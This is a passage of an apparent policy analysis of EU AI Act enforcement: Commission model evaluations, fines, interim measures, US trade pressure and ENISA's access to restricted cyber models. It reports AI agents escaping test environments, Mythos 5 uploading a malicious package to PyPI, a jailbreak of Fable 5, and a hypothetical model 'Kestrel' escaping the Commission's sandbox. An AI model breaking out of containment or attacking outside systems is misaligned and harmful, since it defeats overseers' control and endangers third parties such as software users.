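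The rules on how to guard such a copy are general. Article 78 requires "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" without listing any. Outside experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission must check their security procedures before it appoints them. Panel members must also follow the Commission's rules on classified and sensitive information. But Regulation 2026/1755 doesn't require, for example, that weights stay on computers without an internet connection. The Code's security measures for providers are much more specific than the law's requirements for the people inspecting them.

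With its filters off, Kestrel could also escape the Commission's test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped theirs in July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. The AI Office would be seriously embarrassed if a model broke into someone's servers during a safety test.

Test results also need protection, because a full record of the Kestrel evaluation would contain working attacks and instructions for getting past the filters. The European Commission treats a digital document as not received if it contains malware, so a developer submitting such attacks as evidence would have to present them another way, perhaps by removing the parts that make them run.

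If the case leads to proceedings for a fine, the developer has a right to the documents the Commission mentions in its preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. A company should be able to challenge a test it fails. But the documents could reveal enough about the tasks for the developer to train its next model on them, and the AI Office would then need new tasks for the next evaluation.

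The confidentiality requirements in Article 78 don't affect the rules on sharing information and issuing warnings, so if Kestrel finds a flaw in hospital software during the test, the Commission can presumably alert the software's maker. The article also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

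In June 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports that most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other counts of the unit are a little lower, such as Stan's figure of 36 people in late July.

A unit of 40 people could evaluate a few models a year. If a test like Kestrel's takes eight people three months, including preparation and the report, the unit could run 20 a year by doing nothing else. But staff also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and check the answers to requests for information. If they can spend a quarter of their time on evaluations, they could run five a year. That would be enough to investigate the most worrying cases but not to test every important release.

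The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, including work on cyber offence. The Scientific Panel includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's security chapter, but panel members are part-time advisers and most have university jobs.

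The UK AI Security Institute, the obvious comparison for the AI Office, grew out of a taskforce that the British government launched in 2023 with £100 million. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many as the AI Office's entire safety unit had a year later. Budgets are harder to compare because the Commission pays the AI Office's staff from its general budget, but €9 million for outside help is small next to £100 million. The British institute also has more experience, and the Commission's Action Plan relies on the institute's research.

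The British institute, by contrast, can't compel companies to cooperate. It tests models with their agreement, which they could withdraw without breaking the law. The AI Office has a stronger legal position but a smaller team. A company that expects a weak test may not mind granting access, so the Office needs more testers to make full use of its power.

#### The planned evaluation centre

The Action Plan's first key action is to support, in 2027, an "EU evaluation capacity for AI models", which must include cybersecurity. The Commission will launch a call to set up this centre. It wants the centre to test models' capabilities and providers' safeguards, and to give early warning when it finds a risk. It also expects the centre to support the AI Office's regulatory work.

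The plan also says the centre is supposed to offer providers a European choice when they need outside evaluators under the Code, which may conflict with its work for the Commission. If Kestrel's developer hires the centre in July to test the model before release, the centre is badly placed to test Kestrel for the Commission in November. It would have a recent contract with the provider, which the Commission must consider when judging independence, and it would be checking its own earlier work. Contracts with other providers count too, so a centre with many customers could face this problem in almost every evaluation. The Commission could avoid the problem by paying for the centre's work itself, or by keeping a separate team that never works for providers.

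The AI Office is developing a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal in July 2026, and in October the European Commission described the response as positive, with some questions and concerns. The scores are for evaluators that providers use, but they could also help the Commission choose its own.

### Has the Commission tested a model yet?

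No decision to evaluate a model under Article 92 was publicly known by early December 2026. A spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had responded to the summer's escapes only with requests for information. The published summary of the AI Board's November meeting covers AI incidents and capabilities but doesn't mention a consultation with the Board, which the law requires before an evaluation. This omission is weaker evidence, since the Commission might leave a confidential consultation out of a public summary. ENISA's tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are part of the separate effort to obtain restricted models for cyber defence.

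Preparations were still at an early stage when the Panel first met in person on 23 November. Its members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations and cyber risk, according to the European Commission.

The Commission arguably had good reasons to wait. Logs and internal reports may be more useful than a new test of the models for finding out why the companies' test environments failed to prevent the escapes. A rushed evaluation by a small team could also produce a weak result, which the company would then use against the Commission. But the Commission didn't legally have to wait for the companies' answers, because it can investigate a systemic risk without sending a request first. It could have asked for access to the infrastructure in the autumn to check whether the repaired test environments now prevent escapes, provided the models it wanted to test were on the EU market.

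### Evaluators inside the companies

A single test also goes out of date as soon as the provider changes the model or its safeguards. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. The AI Office is looking at a related idea that it calls embedded evaluation. Independent evaluators would get the kind of access an employee has to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027.

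The AI Office is still asking whether embedded evaluators should see internal-only models, training data and incident records, and whether they should stay permanently or visit from time to time. It also asks on what grounds a provider may delay or redact what evaluators publish, and whether evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. Rotation would address the risk that evaluators who work beside a company's staff for a year may come to see its problems the way the staff do.

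An evaluator working inside the company can see security problems that a visiting tester can't. She might notice that engineers routinely share passwords, or that a model repeatedly tests the limits of its test environment without getting out. Article 92 already allows access at an employee's level, but only for an evaluation with a stated purpose. It would be hard to use that article to justify a permanent EU presence in every leading company, so for now the Commission would probably need the companies' consent.

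## Ordering changes, restricting a model and imposing fines

If the Commission finds that a provider has broken the rules, it can request changes, restrict the model in the EU or impose a fine. It can fine a company for failing to protect its model weights adequately, but the AI Act doesn't clearly let it order the company to improve their security.

### What the Commission can order

Article 93 of the Act, as shown on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* page, lets the Commission "request" that a provider do any of the following:

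- **Point (a):** take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- **Point (b):** reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
- **Point (c):** restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

The Commission may make these requests only "where necessary and appropriate". They are orders in practice, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

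Articles 53 and 54 set out the duties of ordinary providers, such as keeping technical documentation, respecting copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. Point (a) doesn't mention Article 55, which sets out the duties on cybersecurity, systemic risk and incident reporting. Those duties apply "in addition to" the ones in Articles 53 and 54 (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024), so it is hard to argue that an order under point (a) can cover them.

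Lawmakers may have left Article 55 out on purpose. Dealing with systemic risk takes judgement, so it is reasonable to make the Commission test a model before telling the provider what to change. That reasoning works for a model's hacking ability but much less well for unencrypted weights, where the fault and the remedy are both obvious.

Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) includes a recital that gives the Commission some support, stating that providers' obligations should be enforceable through requests for measures, with no exception for Article 55. But the recital also links risk mitigation to systemic risks that the Commission has already identified, and a recital can't add an article to the list in point (a).

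Point (c) has a smaller gap, because the Act, according to Osborne Clarke's copy, defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. By analogy with systems, withdrawing Kestrel, the imaginary model that is good at hacking, would mean stopping further supply, while recalling it would mean cutting off existing customers too. Its developer could do both within minutes if customers use the model through an API. A recall would do little if the developer had published the weights, because downloaded copies would keep working.

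### A provider with poor security

Suppose an employee tells the AI Office that Kestrel's developer keeps an unencrypted backup of the weights on a server that 400 people can reach. The developer admits this when asked, but says encryption would slow its research.

The Commission can't easily use point (a), because the backup has nothing to do with documentation, copyright or the EU representative. To use point (b), it would have to consult the AI Board, carry out an evaluation and then show serious concern about a systemic risk. It could probably show this for Kestrel, because a thief would gain a tool that finds unknown flaws in common software. It would struggle to do so for a model that counts as a systemic-risk model because of its size but has shown no particularly dangerous capabilities, although Article 55 requires adequate security for that model too.

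Point (c) doesn't require an evaluation, so on paper the Commission can take Kestrel off the EU market more easily than it can order the developer to encrypt a backup. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a court could annul a withdrawal if a milder measure would have worked.

Withdrawing Kestrel also wouldn't make its weights safer. The backup would still be on the same server, and a thief could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon whether or not Kestrel was on sale in France. Withdrawal would only put pressure on the developer, through the loss of its European revenue. The Commission might do better to bar new customers until the developer fixes the server, which comes close to ordering the repair.

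### Ending a case with commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the provider of a systemic-risk model then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Commitments may be the most practical way to deal with poor security. Kestrel's developer could promise to encrypt the backup within two weeks, cut the number of people with access from 400 to 20 and pay an outside firm to check every six months. The Commission would get specific promises it can verify, without winning an argument about point (a). The commitments must still address a systemic risk at EU level, but Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation first.

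If the Commission closed proceedings because of a developer's promises, it can reopen them when the developer breaks those promises. Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the Commission's procedure for fines, also lets it reopen them if the developer gave misleading information or the systemic risk has changed significantly. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, objected in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that such a rule creates permanent uncertainty. It wanted cases reopened only when the Commission discovers significant new evidence, but the final regulation doesn't include that limit.

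It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a company just for breaking a commitment. The Act provides for fines when a company ignores a measure "requested" under Article 93, but it is the company that offers a commitment. The regulation blurs this distinction by referring to "measures requested" under the paragraph on commitments. If the courts rejected that wording, the Commission would have to prove the original breach.

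### How large a fine can be

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does one of these things:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act
- fails to answer a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation

The first ground for fines should cover breaches of Article 55, so the Commission can fine a negligent company despite the gap in Article 93. For example, it could fine Kestrel's developer for the unencrypted backup even if nobody had stolen the backup.

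The ceiling is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act. For two companies of different sizes, that gives:

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |

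The maximum fine for the smaller company is 5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger percentage of turnover the smaller the company's turnover is.

Turnover means sales, not profit, so a company that loses money on every model can still be fined up to the full ceiling. Sales outside the EU also count. If the larger company's European sales were only €400 million a year, the maximum fine would exceed them, and the company might consider leaving the market.

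Actual fines may be far below the ceiling. The Commission must set a proportionate fine, considering the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. This gives companies a reason to sign the Code, although the Act doesn't specify how much signing should count in favour of a company that then breaks its commitments.

### From preliminary findings to a decision

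The Commission can demand documents, test a model and request measures before it formally opens proceedings for a fine. Once it has opened proceedings and reached a preliminary view, it must send the provider its findings and allow a response.

The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and may ask for an extension before the deadline passes. The draft regulation allowed only 14 days. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

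The reply may not exceed 50 pages, but at up to 4,700 characters a page, that allows about 40,000 words, and annexes containing only evidence don't count. The three-week deadline is likely to cause more trouble, since the developer would need 15 days of running time alone to repeat the Commission's test of Kestrel. The regulation also provides only for written replies, whereas companies in competition cases can ask for an oral hearing.

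After receiving the findings, the provider can ask for redacted copies of the documents cited in them. Normally only a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the whole file without redactions, apart from the Commission's internal documents. These advisers can't be employees of the provider, must keep the contents secret, and must tell the Commission if they join the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

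This arrangement suits cybersecurity cases because an outside expert could check whether the 100 hacking tasks in the Kestrel test were fair without the engineers training the developer's next model seeing them. But CCIA Europe thought the draft gave the Commission too much discretion over what to redact.

The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, starting when the breach ends if it is a continuing one. If the developer ends the breach by encrypting the backup on 1 September 2028, the Commission has until about 1 September 2033, but a request for information on 1 June 2030 would restart the five years. The Commission can restart the period repeatedly, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in court doesn't count. CCIA Europe wanted the period to pause each time instead of restarting.

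### Keeping a model off the market in an emergency

A procedure with a three-week reply period is too slow if criminals are already using Kestrel to shut down hospitals. Article 5(3) of the regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

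Danger alone, then, isn't enough to justify an interim measure. The Commission would have a good case for one if the developer had broken its own rule about when to release Kestrel. But if the developer's rules were loose and it had followed them, the Commission would again face the problem that neither the Act nor the Code limits a model's hacking ability.

The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens proceedings. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, called this limit arbitrary because investigations of complex models can take a long time. The Commission kept the limit, though it can still request a restriction under Article 93 after opening a case. Uuk also wanted the text to confirm that interim measures can cover models already on sale. The final version doesn't say so expressly, but the Act's definition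 of making a model available covers any supply on the EU market, not only the first.

#### Does the AI Act allow interim measures?

Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures. The Commission added them in an implementing regulation, which is supposed to work out the details of a law without creating new powers. The Act authorised the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may lead to fines. It is doubtful that this wording covers taking a model off the market before such a case has begun.

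CCIA Europe argues that Article 5(3) exceeds the Act. It says EU law grants such powers only over AI systems, and that using them against a model could disrupt many products built on it. It wanted the Commission to delete the provision, or at least guarantee providers a hearing and limit its use to cases of "direct and immediate" risk. Uuk supports the provision as a way to act quickly against serious risks, in line with the EU's precautionary principle. The public argument has mostly been between these two sides, an industry association and a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rather than among independent lawyers.

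Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, including the right to be heard. They normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure.

The AI Act doesn't mention interim measures, but the Commission can point to an old competition case to argue that it may order them anyway. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice allowed it to order interim measures even though the regulation then in force didn't mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end infringements could otherwise become ineffective. But EU lawmakers expressly included interim measures in the Digital Services Act two years before they adopted the AI Act, so they may have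 deliberately left them out of the later law.

The Commission's case seems fairly good if it only suspends sales, because Article 93 already allows that measure. Its case is weaker for any other measure. If the Commission ordered Kestrel's developer to encrypt its backup as an interim measure, it would be using an implementing regulation to fill the gap that lawmakers left in point (a).

### Weaker powers than in competition cases

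The Commission has more tools when it enforces competition law or the Digital Services Act (DSA) against large online platforms:

| Power | AI Act, for models | Competition law | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fine for a main breach | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 10% of turnover | 6% of turnover |
| Highest fine for a misleading answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover |
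| Order to end a breach | Not clearly for Article 55 | Yes | Yes |
| On-site inspections | No | Yes | Yes |
| Periodic penalties | No stated grounds or ceiling | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Interim measures | Only in the implementing regulation | In the main law | In the main law |

The AI Act is stricter about misleading answers, perhaps because the Commission depends on them so much.

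A power to inspect offices would let officials visit the developer's site in Dublin, where they might find evidence of the backup, but EU inspection powers don't extend to a data centre in California. Inspections would be most useful against European companies, or American ones that store their weights in Europe.

The lack of usable periodic penalties, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply, is probably a bigger weakness. Article 101 mentions them in its rules for setting the amount of a penalty. But Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation gave grounds, a procedure or a ceiling for imposing them, and the final regulation doesn't either.

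For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, average daily turnover is about €55 million. The DSA rate would allow a penalty of up to €2.7 million for each day of delay, or about €82 million for 30 days. Under the AI Act, the Commission can take the length of a breach into account when it sets a fine, but the fine doesn't rise automatically with each day of delay.

### Taking the Commission to court

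A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's courts in Luxembourg. The case starts in the General Court, and either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel or reduce a fine but also increase it.

The judges have less power over measures under Article 93. They can annul an unlawful order to withdraw Kestrel, but they can't replace it with their own. Going to court doesn't suspend the order, so the developer would have to ask the judges to suspend it while the case continues.

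These cases can take more than a decade. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024. By the time a dispute about Kestrel ended, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

Even a late ruling could settle questions that matter for all future models, such as what "adequate" cybersecurity means or whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test.

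### Collecting a fine from a company abroad

Under the EU treaties, a Commission decision imposing a fine is enforceable in every member state through the national authorities and courts. The Commission has five years to collect the fine after the decision becomes final, under Regulation 2026/1755. Steps to enforce payment, including those a member state takes at the Commission's request, restart the period.

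The Commission can collect a fine from a company that has a bank account or office in the EU, or customers there who owe it money. Collecting from a company with none of these is much harder, because American courts generally don't enforce foreign penalties and the Commission couldn't count on a Chinese court to do so either.

In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €30.5 million for breaking EU privacy law. Clearview, which had no place of business in the EU, called the decision unenforceable.

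The Commission is more likely to have trouble enforcing its decisions against a small developer that publishes a model for free download than against the largest AI companies, which have European offices and many paying customers. The Commission could order the developer to stop supplying the model in the EU, and could ask European websites to remove the files. But it might never collect the €15 million fine, and Europeans could still download the model from elsewhere.

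### Pressure from Washington

Most of the companies that could face a very large fine are American, and the US government treats EU fines on them as a trade issue. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations that he considered unfair to American companies. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. After the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA that December, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law.

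The pressure continued in 2026. In *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted a "Section 301" investigation, which can lead to tariffs. They were targeting the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act, but the US could use the same procedure against fines under the AI Act. The US can also restrict exports of the models themselves, as it did in the dispute covered in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

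Nagrath (2026) makes the economic case against the Act in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. She argues that compliance costs and potential fines fall disproportionately on American companies and could weaken them in their competition with China. American companies will probably bear most of the cost, but they supply most of the advanced models, and a French or Chinese company with a comparable model has the same duties.

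It is hard to tell how much the American threats influence the Commission. As the EU's trade negotiator, it has a reason to avoid imposing large fines during a tariff dispute. It might prefer binding commitments, which can improve a company's security without the publicity of a €600 million fine. But it fined X after months of these threats, and it sent its first AI Act requests to OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks of gaining the power to do so.

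EU leaders hoped for an easier relationship with the US after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI rules with Congress, but said it would take time. The president's administration still controls tariffs under Section 301, so the threat of tariffs remains despite the election.

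### No order or fine by December 2026

By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly requested any measure under Article 93, ordered an interim measure or fined a provider under Article 101. It also had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, although Bloomberg, according to Stanciuc, reported that it was preparing them.

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission can't fine them for their models' break-ins at other organisations, which happened before the end of July. The Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. The companies already had their duties when the break-ins happened, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when an offence was committed.

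The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a breach continued after 2 August, for example because a company kept testing models in an environment it knew to be unsafe. It could also fine a company for giving a misleading answer to the Commission's requests from August onwards. This is one reason the question about what the companies have changed since the summer is so important.

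Opening proceedings would also limit the Commission, because Article 5(3), read literally, would no longer let it order interim measures over the same conduct. If a new escape showed that a company's test environments were still unsafe, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 or treat the escape as a separate case.

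## Obtaining restricted models for cyber defence

The Commission can fine an AI company, but it can't make one share a model with the people who defend Europe's hospitals and power grids. This became a problem in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than most human experts, and let only chosen partners use it. The Commission had to negotiate for access, and the US government temporarily barred all foreigners from using Mythos. Five months after the announcement, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing a version of the model.

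### From the announcement to the offer

In early April Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme. The partners use the model to search their own code for flaws, so that they can repair them before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, most of the first partners were American, including government agencies and several banks, though the UK AI Security Institute could also test the model.

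Anthropic restricted the model because of the risk of misuse. It wrote in early June that releasing such capabilities to everyone would require very strong safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet.

European politicians objected to being left out. On 12 May, Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, warned that Europe could be left exposed to a new generation of AI-powered attacks. That month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen to request access for ENISA, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but Anthropic declined, citing short notice.

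At the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to learn more about Anthropic's Mythos model and ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

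The next day Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This way of choosing partners also helps Europeans who have no access. If the maker of a widely used operating system fixes a flaw, a hospital in Lyon gets the fix in an ordinary update. But suppose 60 French hospitals share a patient-records program that nobody else uses. An attack on it would never affect 100 million people, so its maker would be low on Anthropic's list. European agencies need access mainly to protect software like this.

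### The dispute over secure access

ENISA couldn't start using Mythos in June because the two sides hadn't agreed on the conditions. A source close to the talks said the EU first had to set up a framework that guaranteed secure access (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed Anthropic's offer but stressed the need for "a clear picture on the potential risks".

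According to heise online, which cited the Financial Times, negotiations were still under way over how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

If a restricted model runs on its developer's computers, ENISA has to send the developer the code it wants checked or give the model access to the systems being tested. The results include flaws that nobody has repaired yet. The developer also wants to monitor use of the model to detect misuse. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days for this purpose with Fable 5, a related model. If it applied a similar rule to ENISA, a company in California could hold a month's worth of information about weaknesses in European government systems.

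Anyone who stole an ENISA employee's login could use Mythos to look for flaws to attack, so Anthropic required all new partners to meet its security standards before giving them access. The two sides haven't published the terms they eventually agreed.

### The US export controls

In June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for approved partners only. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version.

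The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

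On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions, and customers worldwide could use Fable 5 again the next day. Mythos 5 went only to selected American organisations at first. Anthropic said it would coordinate with the US government on extending access to its other partners, including those abroad, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

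The US government attached conditions to lifting the controls, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that his department could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

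OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. At the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process" the company considered best.

Some European lawmakers called the US government's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". The phrase somewhat overstates an interruption of 18 days, but their point is sound. A contract with Anthropic wouldn't have protected ENISA, because the company has to obey American law whatever it has promised a European customer.

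### ENISA's tests in September

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). ENISA also had OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that OpenAI had earlier given ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber.

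Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in July, in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, that ENISA already had restricted access to Mythos. The September announcements make it more likely that ENISA had only the agreement in principle at that point.

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. The model was already one version behind when the Commission announced the access. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September with improvements in cybersecurity, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The Commission's spokesman said ENISA didn't have 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites an insider who said the British institute hadn't received it either, so the EU probably wasn't singled out.

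It also isn't known how strict the safeguards are in the version ENISA received. A tester often has to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and a version with strict safeguards might refuse to help, which would make it less useful for defence.

The day before Regnier's announcement, Anthropic published an assessment of four models that reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a site that distributes software for the programming language Python. The failure of Anthropic's own test environment to contain the model gave the EU good reason to want a secure arrangement before giving it access to government systems.

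### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

OpenAI approached the EU much earlier. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. He said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states and wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure.

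| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Declines a hearing in Parliament, then meets the Commission | Offers the Commission access to a new model |
| June | Offers ENISA access, then has to suspend Mythos 5 | Limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at Washington's request |
| September | ENISA tests Mythos 5, five months after the first announcement of Mythos | ENISA gets GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release |

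The comparison with OpenAI makes Anthropic look slower than it was. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so ENISA was getting a model that was already out, whereas Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available. ENISA had also worked with an OpenAI model before, so they could presumably reuse some of their earlier arrangements. Still, OpenAI had offered access in May without months of lobbying.

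#### Who caused the delay?

Anthropic, the EU and the US government each contributed to the delay. From April to the end of May, Anthropic was responsible for most of it, because it left EU bodies out when it chose its partners. From June, the EU needed time to set up a secure framework, and negotiations over the terms continued.

The export controls explain only part of the remaining delay. They were in force for 18 of the 101 days between the report of Anthropic's offer and the Commission's announcement. The US government's influence probably lasted longer, because Anthropic was still coordinating with it on access for partners abroad. It isn't publicly known whether the government had to approve ENISA's access, or when it did so. Anthropic declined to comment when Techzine asked about the delay.

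The wait used up much of the time that defenders had to prepare. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. ENISA spent more than three of those months waiting, which is over a quarter of the preparation time if the other companies take twelve months and over half if they take six.

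The Commission's role as regulator may have made the talks harder. Bertuzzi notes that leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have preferred to have their models tested by the UK AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory power. Anthropic was negotiating with the Commission over Mythos the same summer the Commission sent it a formal request for information about its security. Anthropic would want to know whether ENISA's testers could tell the AI Office if they found that Mythos easily got around its safeguards. It might equally have seen cooperation as a way to earn goodwill before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission hasn't said whether regulatory pressure affected the talks.

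### Why the AI Act gave no right to Mythos

ENISA got Mythos 5 because Anthropic agreed to provide it. The Next Web and BDM attributed the access to Article 55 of the AI Act, which they said lets regulators examine the most advanced models. But Article 55 sets out what providers must do to manage their models' risks, and does not give regulators the power to examine those models.

The Commission has been able to demand access to models under Article 92 only since 2 August, and only for supervision. It could use this power to check whether Anthropic has underestimated the risks of Mythos, but not to search the software of 60 French hospitals for vulnerabilities, because that would test the hospitals' software rather than Anthropic's compliance.

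The Commission might not have had to argue about whether Mythos 5 was on the EU market. Techzine describes Fable 5 as the same model with more restrictions, and Anthropic sells Fable 5 worldwide. Under the Commission's guidelines, the AI Office could therefore argue that the two count as one model and that it may evaluate either version. That would help the AI Office as a regulator, but it would not give ENISA any more right to use Mythos for defence.

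The Act could make a developer more reluctant to share a model that has no public version with European defenders. The developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier sections, might find that giving the model to one grid operator in Portugal, even for free, counts as placing it on the market and triggers all the duties for systemic-risk models. A company that wants to avoid those duties has a reason to exclude Europe from its access programme.

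#### Could access for defenders count as reducing risk?

A lawyer for the hospitals could instead argue that a provider fails to mitigate a risk created by its own model when it shuts out European defenders. Article 55 obliges providers to mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and one way to make attacks less harmful is to let defenders repair their software first. If somebody stole Mythos, European hospitals that had already used it to find and repair flaws in their software would be much safer.

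The argument has some force when applied to theft, but is unlikely to succeed. The Act lets providers choose their measures, and Anthropic could answer that keeping the model from most of the world already reduces the risk, since each new user adds a login that somebody could steal. The argument is weaker still for attacks with other companies' models, because Anthropic has to deal only with the risks of its own model.

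Even if the Commission accepted the argument, it would have to choose which defenders the provider must serve, and the Act gives no criteria for doing so.

### The Action Plan of July 2026

The Commission responded on 7 July with its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI, a week after the export controls ended. The plan, which has no legal force, contains nine key actions on evaluating models, getting access to them, fixing flaws and building European alternatives. Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it and that the focus would be on enforcing existing rules, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

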